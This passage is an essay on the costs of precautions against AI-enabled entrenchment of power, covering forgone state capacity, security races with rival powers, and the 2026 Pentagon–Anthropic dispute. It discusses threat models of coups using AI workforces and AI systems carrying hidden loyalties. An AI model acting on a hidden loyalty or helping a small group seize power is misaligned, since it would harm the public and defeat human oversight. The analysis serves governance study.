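Most of the less burdensome measures delay the benefit. Users wait for an audit to finish, researchers wait for a second signature, and the public waits for a new hacking tool while defenders use it to repair critical systems.

Other losses are permanent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies, whereas one that gives a legislature monitored access can withdraw it. Rules can have permanent effects too. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that the United States exists because colonists broke British law, and wondered whether AI systems that always upheld the law would prevent healthy breakaways of that kind. Davidson agreed that nobody should make today's rules unchangeable and said that people need a way to change them together. Without one, a precaution meant to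 stop rulers from entrenching themselves could make existing laws permanent.

It also matters who loses. A rule that stops a president from sending police robots to break up an opposition rally denies him something he wants, but the public loses nothing. If we counted his loss, every constitutional limit on power would seem to require a large sacrifice.

Lost profits, too, may be a transfer to customers rather than a loss to society. Davidson expects competition among American companies to push down the price that the rest of the world pays for AI, whereas a dictator could force them all to charge an extortionate price. If a monopolist would charge $50 a month and competitors charge $30, each customer keeps $20 a month that would have gone to the seller. The public is worse off only if lower profits lead to worse systems or slower research.

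Some precautions restrict both legitimate and illegitimate uses of power. A commander who needs three signatures is less able to stage a coup and also less able to answer a surprise attack. The slower response is a cost to the public, even though the same rule takes away a power that nobody should have.

Would-be rulers may lose less from precaution than they think. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders would want protection against coups if they did not know who would end up in control. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that most powerful people today would lose out if a rival took over. Still, a leader who expects to win will resist a precaution, which makes it harder to introduce even when the public loses nothing by it.

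### Forgone gains and countervailing catastrophes

A countervailing catastrophe is an unacceptable outcome that the precaution makes more likely. For example, separate developers could fall so far behind a rival power that it conquers the country, or wide access could let someone build a devastating biological weapon. If separate developers instead take an extra two years to improve the tax office, the country forgoes a gain.

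Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) draws a similar line between "opportunity benefits" and "substitute risks". Strict testing of medicines protects people from bad drugs but keeps good ones from patients who need them, which is a lost opportunity benefit. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal, which is a substitute risk. People can die in either case, so for the argument about AI this distinction matters less than whether a precaution leaves anyone below an acceptable minimum. A patient who dies waiting for a drug has fallen below that minimum, even though she lost only a benefit.

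A numerical example shows why this distinction matters more than the other two. Suppose entrenchment has a value of −100, life without advanced AI 0, concentrated control 20 if it goes well, and dispersed control 10.

- If the worst outcome of dispersal is 0, maximin selects dispersal. The forgone gain is 10, and the argument holds as long as people care little about that 10 compared with avoiding −100.
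- If dispersal could also end in an engineered pandemic that counts as −100, the worst outcomes are equal and maximin gives no reason to choose either option.
- If the pandemic counts as −120 and could happen only under dispersal, maximin selects concentration.

In the last two cases it makes no difference how little people care about the 10. A forgone gain tests the fourth premise of the precautionary argument, that people care little about gains. A countervailing catastrophe undermines the third premise, that the cautious option has an acceptable worst outcome.

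A pandemic or a war could happen under either arrangement, so the worst case of both options includes a catastrophe. Anyone applying maximin strictly would then have to ask which arrangement makes the catastrophe more likely or more severe. A defender of precaution who had hoped to avoid probabilities therefore needs at least rough comparisons of likelihood.

A precaution that could cause a different catastrophe should be redesigned, even though one that only forgoes a gain may be worth accepting as it is. For example, if publishing a dangerous ability to guard against entrenchment creates the risk of a pandemic, sharing it only with a small group of auditors and legislators would give up some of that protection but remove much of the new danger.

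### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's older objection to the precautionary principle was that it is paralysing. He took the principle in a strong form, which requires regulators to act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Acting and doing nothing both usually create some risk, so a regulator who followed the principle consistently could do neither.

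Sunstein illustrated this with arsenic in American drinking water. A stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives annually or more than a hundred. But the expense could force some water companies to close, and their customers might turn to private wells that contain even more arsenic. Spending may also cause deaths by making people poorer. Some researchers had estimated one death for every $7.25 million of regulatory expense. Sunstein did not vouch for that figure, but if it is right, a $200 million rule could cause nearly thirty deaths. Someone determined to avoid the worst outcome could therefore have reason to fear either limit.

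One reply is that hardly anyone defends the principle he attacked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the harms of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Gardiner's principle is narrower still, because it applies only when the cautious option has an acceptable worst outcome. If every option could end in catastrophe, his principle doesn't apply, so it doesn't forbid them all.

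Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) give another reply in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*. They agree that banning pesticides in a poor country might protect the environment but cause a famine, but they attribute the mistake to viewing the decision too narrowly. Someone adding up expected costs and benefits would make the same mistake if she left out the famine. They propose applying the precautionary principle to the precautions as well.

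These replies remove the paralysis, but they help less with AI than with many environmental questions, because conquest and engineered pandemics are severe and too plausible for a defender of dispersal to dismiss. She has to compare one catastrophe with another. Sunstein would welcome that, though he thought a principle amended this way would look increasingly like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves results about precaution and trade-offs much like Peterson's. These results are not yet a problem for the defender, since comparing two catastrophes does not commit her to trading either of them for money.

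Sunstein also accepted "prudent avoidance", which means taking steps against a possible danger when the burden is small. Whistleblower protection and basic audits would probably qualify, so his objection applies mainly to burdensome precautions.

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, concluded that precaution must be applied symmetrically, so that a remedy gets the same scrutiny as the danger it is meant to prevent. The Internet Encyclopedia describes his example of a lake that seems to be dying. People can either add iron acetate, which harms the animals that drink from the lake, or do nothing. The death of the lake is valued at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

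| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst outcome of adding iron is a dead lake and poisoned animals, so maximin selects doing nothing, even though adding iron looks cautious. Hansson considers doing nothing the truly precautionary choice. Many people would still want to treat the lake, and they could reasonably take this as a reason to doubt maximin. But the example does show that adopting a measure to prevent harm does not by itself make the measure precautionary.

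Both sides of the AI debate must apply the same standard of evidence to each danger. A defender of dispersal who takes entrenchment seriously because its mechanisms are credible, without asking for a probability, must treat misuse by terrorists the same way. An advocate of a single national project who fears falling behind a rival cannot demand proof that the project would lead to a coup. People who apply the same standard may still find that one danger is worse or harder to reverse.

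Hansson also warned that choices that are cautious individually can be incautious when taken together. Ten government departments might each choose the AI supplier with the best security record. If they all pick the same company, the whole state comes to depend on it, and a hidden loyalty in its systems would reach all ten departments.

### How precautions can backfire

A precaution can also increase the danger it is supposed to reduce. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials. Suppose, for illustration, that oversight reduces the chance of a company coup from 4 percent to 1 percent but raises the chance of a coup by officials from 2 percent to 4 percent. The total chance of a coup then falls from about 6 percent to about 5, which is a third of the reduction in company coups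 alone.

Dispersal among companies can have a similar effect. Davidson told AXRP that a few competing developers might be in a weak position if the head of state demanded AI without safeguards. A company that refuses may fear losing the contract to a competitor, a risk a single developer would not face. He still thinks several regulated projects would be safer than one, but their number alone would not protect them from the government.

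Whoever interprets the rules also gains power. Forethought discusses training AI systems to follow a committee's judgement when the rules are unclear, and warns that the committee could use the systems' complete deference to stage a coup. Courts today do not have that power, because soldiers and officials would ignore a sufficiently unreasonable ruling.

Publicity is another hazard. Detailed accounts of how a small group could take over may give ideas to people who want to try, and Forethought's scenarios carry some of that risk. Leaders who believe their rivals are planning to seize power may try to do it first. 80,000 Hours suggests less adversarial language and a focus on work that power-seekers would find hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency.

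Guarding against the danger from officials requires a different remedy, dividing the oversight. Forethought wants legislative committees and courts to supervise any centralised AI project, ideally together with allied countries. A president who controlled the only inspectors could use them to learn what the companies' systems can do and keep that knowledge from his opponents. That would be much harder if opposition legislators received the same reports.

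## Forgone state capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to collect revenue, enforce the law and deliver services, and AI can improve all three. Precaution forgoes only the gains that depend on putting one body in control of the systems, merging databases that agencies now hold separately, or removing the officials who carry out decisions. For example, barring the police from tax records loses no revenue if the tax office can collect just as much without sharing them.

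### Services

Much of the recent evidence on services comes from British trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts, searches and summarises inside office software. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes a trial that gave it to 20,000 government employees from October to December 2024. In a survey, 7,115 users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but each picked a range of minutes rather than an exact figure, and there was no comparison group.

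Two departments that looked more closely were less enthusiastic. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) asked the holders of the department's 1,000 licences to keep diaries, and about a third did. It counted time as lost if nobody used the output, or if people did the task only because they had the tool. Copilot still saved an average of 1.3 hours on drafting a document, but scheduling took 0.6 hours longer. The evaluation found no evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive. It also observed 11 people doing set tasks. Those using Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others, but they took over four minutes longer to analyse a spreadsheet and did it worse. With so few people, these results are little more than anecdotal.

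The Department for Work and Pensions, in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence, adjusting for their jobs, grades and keenness on AI. It estimated that Copilot saved each user 19 minutes a day, or about 4 percent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The staff had not received licences at random, they estimated their own savings, and none worked on the front line. Today's AI systems are much more capable than an assistant from 2024, so the trial probably understates what a government could now save.

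None of these savings needed concentrated control. Copilot retrieves only documents that the user could already open, and Civil Service World's *Copilot trial* reports that the pensions department did not use it to make decisions or replace staff. Chatbots can also produce savings without concentrated control. IGC's *Harnessing AI and Data for Tax Administration* (2026) reports that the British tax authority's digital assistant had 5.48 million interactions in 2024, and that 62 percent of them never reached a human adviser.

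The British government puts the potential gains from digital technology at up to £45 billion a year, of which up to £36 billion would come from simplifying and automating services. In an answer to Parliament reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026) page, a minister called the total an estimate of opportunity and not a forecast. Auditors have found that departments do not properly understand what their services cost, according to PublicTechnology's *Great services drive had limited progress, NAO report finds* (2025), so any saving is hard to confirm. Many public bodies also still run outdated systems, according to Gallagher (2026) in *AI only works well if the foundations are strong*. Gains missed because of those systems are not losses from precaution.

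### Revenue and enforcement

The clearest evidence of a large revenue gain comes from Senegal, a much poorer country. In 2022 the property tax in Dakar, the capital region, raised about $11 million, roughly 7 percent of its potential. Field officials had been estimating property values by judgement. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, to either that method or a formula that combined satellite data with features the officials recorded on tablets. They also tried a simpler formula that needed only location and built area.

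Professional assessors valued 2,289 of the properties to provide a standard. The first formula cut the gap between official and market values by 45 percent compared with the officials' judgement, and the simpler one cut it by 56 percent. The simpler formula did better because officials had entered wrong details for the first. It raised the total tax assessed by 68 percent, and the tax that owners paid rose from 8.5 to 35 times the cost of assessment. It also made the tax fairer. The effective rate on the most expensive fifth of properties had been 1.7 percent, less than half the rate on the cheapest fifth, and the formula raised it to 6.6 percent.

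Another experiment in Senegal had the opposite result. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the rest. The algorithm's audits detected 47 percent less evasion. Hidden income, unlike a house, does not show up in satellite images, and the inspectors knew things about local firms that were not in the data. Merging databases might have helped the algorithm by giving it more records, but the researchers estimated that a machine-learning system would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

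Richer countries use AI more, but their published figures show less benefit from it. The share of tax administrations using AI rose from 9 percent in 2016 (OECD, *Tax administration then and now*, 2025) to 69 percent in 2023 (VATupdate, *OECD Report Tax Administration 2025*, 2025). They use it most often for enforcement. Greece, for example, compares satellite images to find undeclared buildings (Bloomberg Law, *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection*, 2025). Yet the OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) finds that auditors correct about the same share of returns as in 2014 and that audits bring in less additional tax. The report suggests that people may have become more honest because they know how much data the authorities hold. If so, AI may be raising revenue that audit figures cannot capture.

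*OECD report finds limited AI use in tax administrations amid regulatory barriers* (Danes, 2025) relays the OECD's view that restrictions on using tax data have held AI back, but gives no estimate of the revenue lost.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes SlimmeCheck, a system Amsterdam built to flag welfare applications for possible fraud. In testing, it was more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and it performed worse than the existing method. The city dropped it after a series of bias audits. The audits did not reduce the city's enforcement capacity, because the system would not have added any.

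### What each gain requires

The table sorts the main uses by whether they depend on anything that precaution would restrict. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Use of AI | Does it need central control, merged data or fewer officials? | Loss from precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, searching, answering questions | No | Close to nothing |
| Valuing property | It needs fewer officials to judge values | Close to nothing if owners can appeal |
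| Choosing whom to audit | It may benefit from linked records | Some undetected evasion |
| Paying benefits automatically | It needs linked records and few officials | Delay, unless the rules exempt payments |
| Imposing penalties automatically | It needs few officials | Staff costs and delay |
| Searching everyone's records for suspects | It needs merged data | Some undetected crime |

Dakar achieved these gains under an existing division of powers, in which the tax administration values property and generates the bills, while a separate body, the national treasury, delivers them and collects the money. The formula needed no access to bank records, phone data or police files. It did replace officials' judgement, so a rule that kept a person in charge of every valuation would have given up much of the gain, and it would do little to prevent entrenchment. A published formula makes it harder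 for a ruler to punish an opponent with an inflated tax bill, because neighbours can see that the same formula gives similar houses a lower value.

Using several suppliers would also leave most of these gains intact. Participants in an Australian trial of Copilot worried about becoming locked in to one vendor (Digital Transformation Agency, *Evaluation findings*). A government that runs two assistants has to train staff on both and may pay more for its licences, but it can still draft letters if one supplier fails or makes political demands.

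Precaution and capacity do conflict for the uses at the bottom of the table. A government cannot search everyone's records at once unless it can access them all at once, and it cannot penalise people within seconds if an official has to read each file first.

### The case of weak states

The case for a large loss starts with countries where the state can barely function. Rich countries already collect their taxes and run their clinics, so AI mostly makes this work cheaper or faster. In a poor country, better tax collection could pay for a clinic where none exists. IGC notes that limited tax capacity has been a key constraint on revenue in developing countries, and Dakar's property tax is a severe example. A government this weak also struggles to protect its citizens from criminals or to deliver food after a flood.

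This argument is powerful because people in such countries often lack the acceptable minimum that Rawls assumes in his defence of caution, and even a delay can be fatal for them.

Dakar did not need concentration to build capacity, which weakens the argument against precaution. Its officials lacked information about property values, and the formula supplied it. They undervalued expensive houses even when researchers only showed them photographs, which suggests that the cause was ignorance of the values rather than bribes from owners. Many weak states lack similar basic information, such as who owns a plot of land or which villages have no nurse. A ministry can fill such gaps with its own records and modest software. Poor countries therefore give up much less through precaution than a comparison between a working state and a failing one would suggest.

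Broad taxation can even guard against entrenchment, because a ruler who relies on millions of taxpayers has to worry about what they will tolerate. 80,000 Hours points out that governments now have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and productive, since such citizens pay more tax. That reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the revenue.

### The same capacity in a ruler's hands

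But the abilities that would help weak states also serve repression. An address register that helps nurses find unvaccinated children can also lead police to the homes of strike organisers. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched Chinese authorities' purchases of facial-recognition systems with records of local unrest. They found that unrest led to larger purchases, which then reduced unrest. The firms that won the contracts also developed more software afterwards, including for commercial customers, so political control and innovation reinforced each other. The study covers one technology in one country that was already an autocracy, so it cannot show whether AI helps to create one.

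Sania and colleagues later traced six AI systems, in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, through ten stages from first idea to current use. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected these features to vary with the type of regime. The features include merged administrative data, gaps in the law and safeguards that users ignore.

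Moscow's Sfera system began as a convenient way to pay for the metro by face scan. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. In Xinjiang, officials combined medical, utility, location and communications data on the Uyghur population. The cameras there were advanced, but simple rules decided whom to detain. The danger came less from sophisticated software than from the amount of data in one place. This suggests that limits on merging data matter even where a state's AI is far from the best.

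The study also complicates the case for dispersal, because keeping databases separate achieves little unless somebody checks who searches them and why. Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, where businesses and neighbourhood associations own much of the data. This arrangement is about as fragmented as surveillance can be. Yet officers often give vague reasons for their searches, which makes audits ineffective, and informal sharing helps federal agencies get around state laws.

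Six cases cannot show how often useful systems become instruments of repression. Sania and colleagues chose systems used for surveillance, policing or control of information, and left the study of features that might prevent abuse to future research. Many governments hold merged records and do not jail protesters. But the cases do establish that a change of purpose is a realistic possibility, including in democracies, which is all Gardiner's principle requires of a threat.

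Governments have been unable to use most of the data they collect, and AI also weakens this accidental protection. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that after the US National Security Agency spent billions of dollars on mass collection, it could point to only one thing the programme had helped to catch, an $8,500 donation to a terrorist group. Language models can now read and connect such records. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that individual rights survive for now thanks to "the good fortune of incompetence". State incompetence also does harm, however, and in some countries it leaves mothers without a clinic.

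### One data system or several

A hypothetical country loses revenue because people hide income and property. It could merge tax, land, bank, benefit and police records into one system. Software would search all the records every night, calculate what each person owes and take the money from their bank account the next day. Alternatively, each agency could keep its own database. The tax office could ask the land registry who owns a house, but it would need a warrant to see a bank account, and an official would have to approve every demand for money.

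Suppose the unified system finds 100,000 cases a year worth $2,000 each, or $200 million in total, and the divided system finds 90 percent of them. These made-up figures illustrate where the losses arise.

| | What the divided system loses | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10,000 cases that show up only in merged records | $20 million |
| Speed | Three months' delay on $180 million, at 4 percent interest | $1.8 million |
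| Money: officials | One hour on each of 90,000 cases, at $40 an hour | $3.6 million |
| Money: warrants | 5,000 warrants at $400 each | $2 million |
| Money: computers | Separate systems and secure links between them | $10 million |

The losses add up to about $37 million, a little under a fifth of what the unified system brings in. A country that collects none of this money today would still gain about $163 million from the divided system. Part of the $37 million may not be a loss. If 5 percent of the automatic demands are mistaken, the unified system takes $10 million a year from people who owe nothing, and an official who cancels such a demand is helping the public.

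The loss depends most on the share of cases that show up only in merged records. If that share were half, the loss would rise to about $115 million, more than half of the total. Senegal's experience suggests that merging adds little for property tax, but it might help a lot against people who spread their income across dozens of companies. The tax office could find some of these cases without a full merger if the law let it match particular records, such as company ownership against tax returns, and required it to delete the results that raised no suspicion.

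Delay would do more harm in paying benefits than in collecting tax. After a flood, the unified system could pay every affected household the next day. If an official had to review each file first, a family with no savings might go hungry while it waited. But a government can automate payments and still require an official's approval for penalties. A mistaken payment costs the treasury some money, which is less serious than a family losing its home to a mistaken seizure. A ruler who wants to crush his opponents also needs the power to take things away from them. He could threaten to stop their payments, so stopping a payment should require approval too.

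Suppose the president wants to ruin everyone who has donated to the opposition. A loyal technician could use the unified system to list them and empty their bank accounts overnight. With the divided system, the president would need warrants from judges and approval from officials, and the people running several databases would see what he was asking for. They might all comply, but the process would take longer, and more people could warn the press.

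A government could not get this protection from quick, cheap approvals. Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that Israeli analysts spent only 20 seconds checking each target recommended by Lavender, a military AI system, just long enough to confirm that the person was male. At that speed, checking 90,000 tax demands would cost $20,000 instead of $3.6 million, but officials would catch few mistakes and probably no abuses.

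### Officials who can refuse

A state that relies on human workers is slow partly because those workers have to agree to do the work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours observes that anyone who needs that many workers has to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. Leaders with an AI workforce can skip this persuasion. They also save on salaries, training and sick leave, so replacing workers with AI makes a government cheaper but also removes a check on it.

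Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 88 percent. If automation leaves only two of them, that chance falls to 19 percent. Real officials do not decide independently, because fear spreads and a minister can replace whoever objects. Officials have also carried out many of the worst orders in history. But a refusal can delay an order, expose it or encourage others to refuse.

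Officials who can refuse unlawful orders can also obstruct lawful ones. A land registrar may sit on a reform that would hurt his relatives, or a clerk may demand a bribe before issuing a permit. In the audit experiment of Bachas and colleagues, audits chosen by an algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors. The gap could be foot-dragging, but the algorithm's audits also found less evasion, so some inspectors may have skipped them because they could tell the effort would be wasted. It is hard to tell from the outside whether an official is lazy or has good reasons, so a government that removes lazy officials will usually remove some who had good reasons too.

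Not every official provides a check worth paying for. The valuers in Dakar, for example, mostly supplied estimates, and poor ones. Having someone who can refuse matters much more when the state uses force or takes something away, as in an arrest, an eviction or the freezing of a bank account. Soldiers are the extreme case, though an army's use of AI also affects a country's defence. A government could automate most of its estimates, drafting and payments and still keep people in charge of coercion, with enough job security to refuse without ending their careers. Their salaries are a cost of precaution, but a small part of what a modern state spends.

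AI systems trained to refuse unlawful orders could take over some of this role. They would have no pension to lose or family to fear for. But a government would have to buy them from several suppliers, since copies of one system would share any hidden loyalty.

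## Forgone security against rival powers

A country that gives up some tax revenue for the sake of precaution is still a free country, but one that loses a war to a stronger power may not be. Critics of dispersed control say that it could leave a democracy too weak to defend itself. Their argument has four premises:

1. A rival power will build and use advanced AI without the same restraint.
2. Concentrating AI at home would give the country a larger lead over that rival.
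3. Precautions against entrenchment give up the larger lead.
4. Without that lead, the country risks a defeat that its people could not accept.

If all four are true, defeat is a countervailing catastrophe, and dispersal no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum. If people could live with a smaller lead, they forgo only a gain in influence or trade. Most writers on the subject are thinking of the United States and China, but the reasoning would apply to any two rivals.

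### How the rival would behave

A rival can limit how it uses AI or how fast it develops it. Beraja and colleagues found that China's government already buys more facial-recognition systems after local unrest, so it is unlikely to give up AI's political uses for fear of entrenching itself. Its speed is harder to predict. A ruler who depends on an AI-run army has reason to worry that it has hidden loyalties or unintended goals, and might slow down to check for them. But he would be doing so to protect himself, and would have no reason to share control.

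It also matters whether the rival's speed depends on what the other country does. An American national project might provoke China into going faster, but only if China is holding back to some degree now. So the claims that China is already going as fast as it can and that centralisation would make it speed up cannot both be entirely right.

### Whether one project would have a larger lead

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would change if Western developers merged. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Hadshar and Davidson offer the analysis as a rough research note.

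The main attraction of a merger is computing power. Several American companies each own a share of the chips that train the best systems, and a single project could use them all and reach a given level of ability sooner. This might even make the race with China less intense. A country that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead when AI first becomes capable enough to be dangerous, which is when safety work is most valuable.

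Several effects could cancel this advantage. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and with fewer independent teams it might produce fewer new ideas. China might merge its own developers in response, and could do so faster. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Some invented figures show how these effects could add up.

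| | Months of American lead |
|---|---|
| Lead before the merger | 6 |
| Pooled computing power | +4 |
| Bureaucracy and lost innovation | −2 |
| China's response | −3 |
| Better protection against theft | +1 |
| Lead after the merger | 6 |

Here the merger achieves nothing. The lead would grow to eight months if China's response were worth one month instead of three, and shrink to four if it were worth five. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to say which is closest to the truth.

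A spy who copies a model's weights can wipe out a lead overnight. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, a bigger budget and access to the government's best protection. But foreign spies would try harder and start earlier to break into it. A very large project might also employ more people in more buildings than the separate companies had, which would give spies more ways in. Governments could instead protect several companies to the same standard, or require the companies to protect themselves. Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would want them more. China is among the most capable of those thieves and would have the strongest motive, so a merger would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China.

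Merging American AI developers into one project would reduce racing among them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulators can restrain companies that remain separate. Competition also has some benefits, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A merger might also increase the pressure to race against China, because a government that created a national project to beat China would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

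Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger of AI developers would have an unclear effect on the American lead, and they are also unsure whether it would be good or bad overall. They tentatively guess that it would be net bad because it would concentrate power. That guess is not independent support for precaution, because it depends on the same fear of concentrated power. Their analysis of the lead is more useful here. If a merger would not reliably increase the lead, a country that refuses to merge its developers is not clearly giving up any security.

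### The case for a national project

Supporters of a national project put much more weight on speed and secrecy. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, cites former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for the idea of an American "Manhattan project for AI". In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expected AI that could automate AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and he thought a lead of even a few months could then be decisive in war. He also thought private companies had little hope of protecting such systems from Chinese intelligence without the government's help. A comfortable lead would give a country time to make its systems safe, work it might have to skip if a rival were close behind.

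Aschenbrenner also argued that this power is safer with an elected government than with a start-up. This should trouble defenders of dispersal, because a coup by the head of a company would be entrenchment as much as a coup by a president. Governments have courts, legislatures and a chain of command that have restrained powerful people before, while a company's chief executive may answer to a board he chose.

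The original Manhattan Project is not a reassuring example of such restraint, however. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and they were told very little. Harry Truman, President Roosevelt's vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. Secrecy that protects a project from foreign spies also hides it from the legislators who are supposed to supervise it.

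The argument about espionage is the strongest part of the case, but it is a better argument for tighter security than for a merger, since the government could guard three companies as well as one. The argument about speed does require a merger, or at least pooled chips. If a few months could decide a war, even a modest chance of gaining them would be very valuable. Aschenbrenner's supporters still have to show that the extra computing power would outweigh the effects of bureaucracy and China's response.

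### Investment instead of nationalisation

Bostrom proposes developing AGI through open global investment instead of nationalising it. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world would buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and could block unsafe products, but it would commit not to seize the companies. Bostrom thinks the present arrangement is already roughly like this, so supporting the model largely means resisting proposals to nationalise.

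His most detailed example is a single American company whose ordinary shares carry one vote each, while other classes carry 10 or 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy the ordinary shares, but the company might sell the shares with more votes only to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The company would keep some of its data centres abroad, so that a government that seized its headquarters would not get everything.

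A rival with shares in the company has something to lose by attacking it. A Chinese state fund that owned a tenth of the company, for example, would receive a tenth of the dividends if the Americans succeeded. Bostrom suggests that such a stake might make a rival somewhat less willing to join a risky race. But China could take the dividends and still build its own systems, so the stake would help most if China's leaders cared more about being shut out than about being first.

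Bostrom also argues that his model would spread ownership more widely than nationalisation would. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population.

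But wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. Millions of small shareholders could not detect a hidden loyalty in a company's systems. In the one-company version, the government might also hold back the company's competitors and let it buy them, which would concentrate AI as much as a national project would. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. A defender of precaution would prefer several, with independent auditors. The country would then forgo any speed a merger might have added, but it would lose nothing it has now.

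### What a lead of a few months can buy

The value of a lead depends on its length and on what the leader can do in that time. Suppose the best American models are three months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In that time, American defenders can search their networks for flaws before Chinese attackers have an equally good tool, and American intelligence agencies briefly have better hacking tools than their opponents. American developers could also pause for up to three months to fix a safety problem without falling behind.

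A three-month lead in AI is much too short to give a country an advantage in weapons that have to be manufactured. If an army takes three years to design and build a new kind of drone with the help of the best AI, a rival three months behind will have had equally good AI for 33 of those 36 months. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so it would be extremely reckless for either to attack the other because it had slightly better software.

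The lead could matter more if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose the leading country's systems make research ten times faster, and its rival reaches the same point three months later. In those three months the leader makes 30 months of progress at today's pace. That might be enough to produce weapons or methods of attack that the rival cannot counter. Aschenbrenner worries about this possibility, and nobody can rule it out. Faster research would also make theft far more damaging, because a rival that stole the leader's model weights could start its own rapid research at once. A country that expects research to accelerate therefore has at least as much reason to invest in security as in a merger.

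Most precautions against entrenchment would only slightly reduce a country's lead over rival powers. A developer's researchers can keep working on the next system while an audit delays a release by six weeks. The army might get each new system six weeks late, which is half of a three-month advantage, but it could run its own tests during the audit. Briefing opposition legislators and protecting whistleblowers take no computing power. Keeping developers separate and requiring several officers to approve an attack would sacrifice more security.

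A country can be safe while behind a rival, as long as it is close enough that the rival would lose more by attacking than it could gain. Most countries are well behind both the United States and China in AI, and they have not lost their independence. Some of them rely on American protection, though, so they could be in danger if the United States fell far behind. The security argument against precaution is weakest when precaution would only shrink a small lead, and strongest when it would turn that lead into a long and growing lag.

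### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 offers some evidence about what is lost by limiting military and police uses of AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

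In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop those as well. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without them. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and others, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He used two laws to do this, according to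 Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

The Pentagon's main worry was that Claude might fail or refuse when soldiers needed it. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also said that Anthropic expected the Pentagon to call in real time to request exceptions to the limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says he also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s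 Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system.

Hegseth also objected that unelected executives should not have a veto over military operations. This is a serious objection for anyone who worries about entrenchment, because a company that could switch off an army's AI whenever it disapproved would have enormous power, and voters could not remove its managers.

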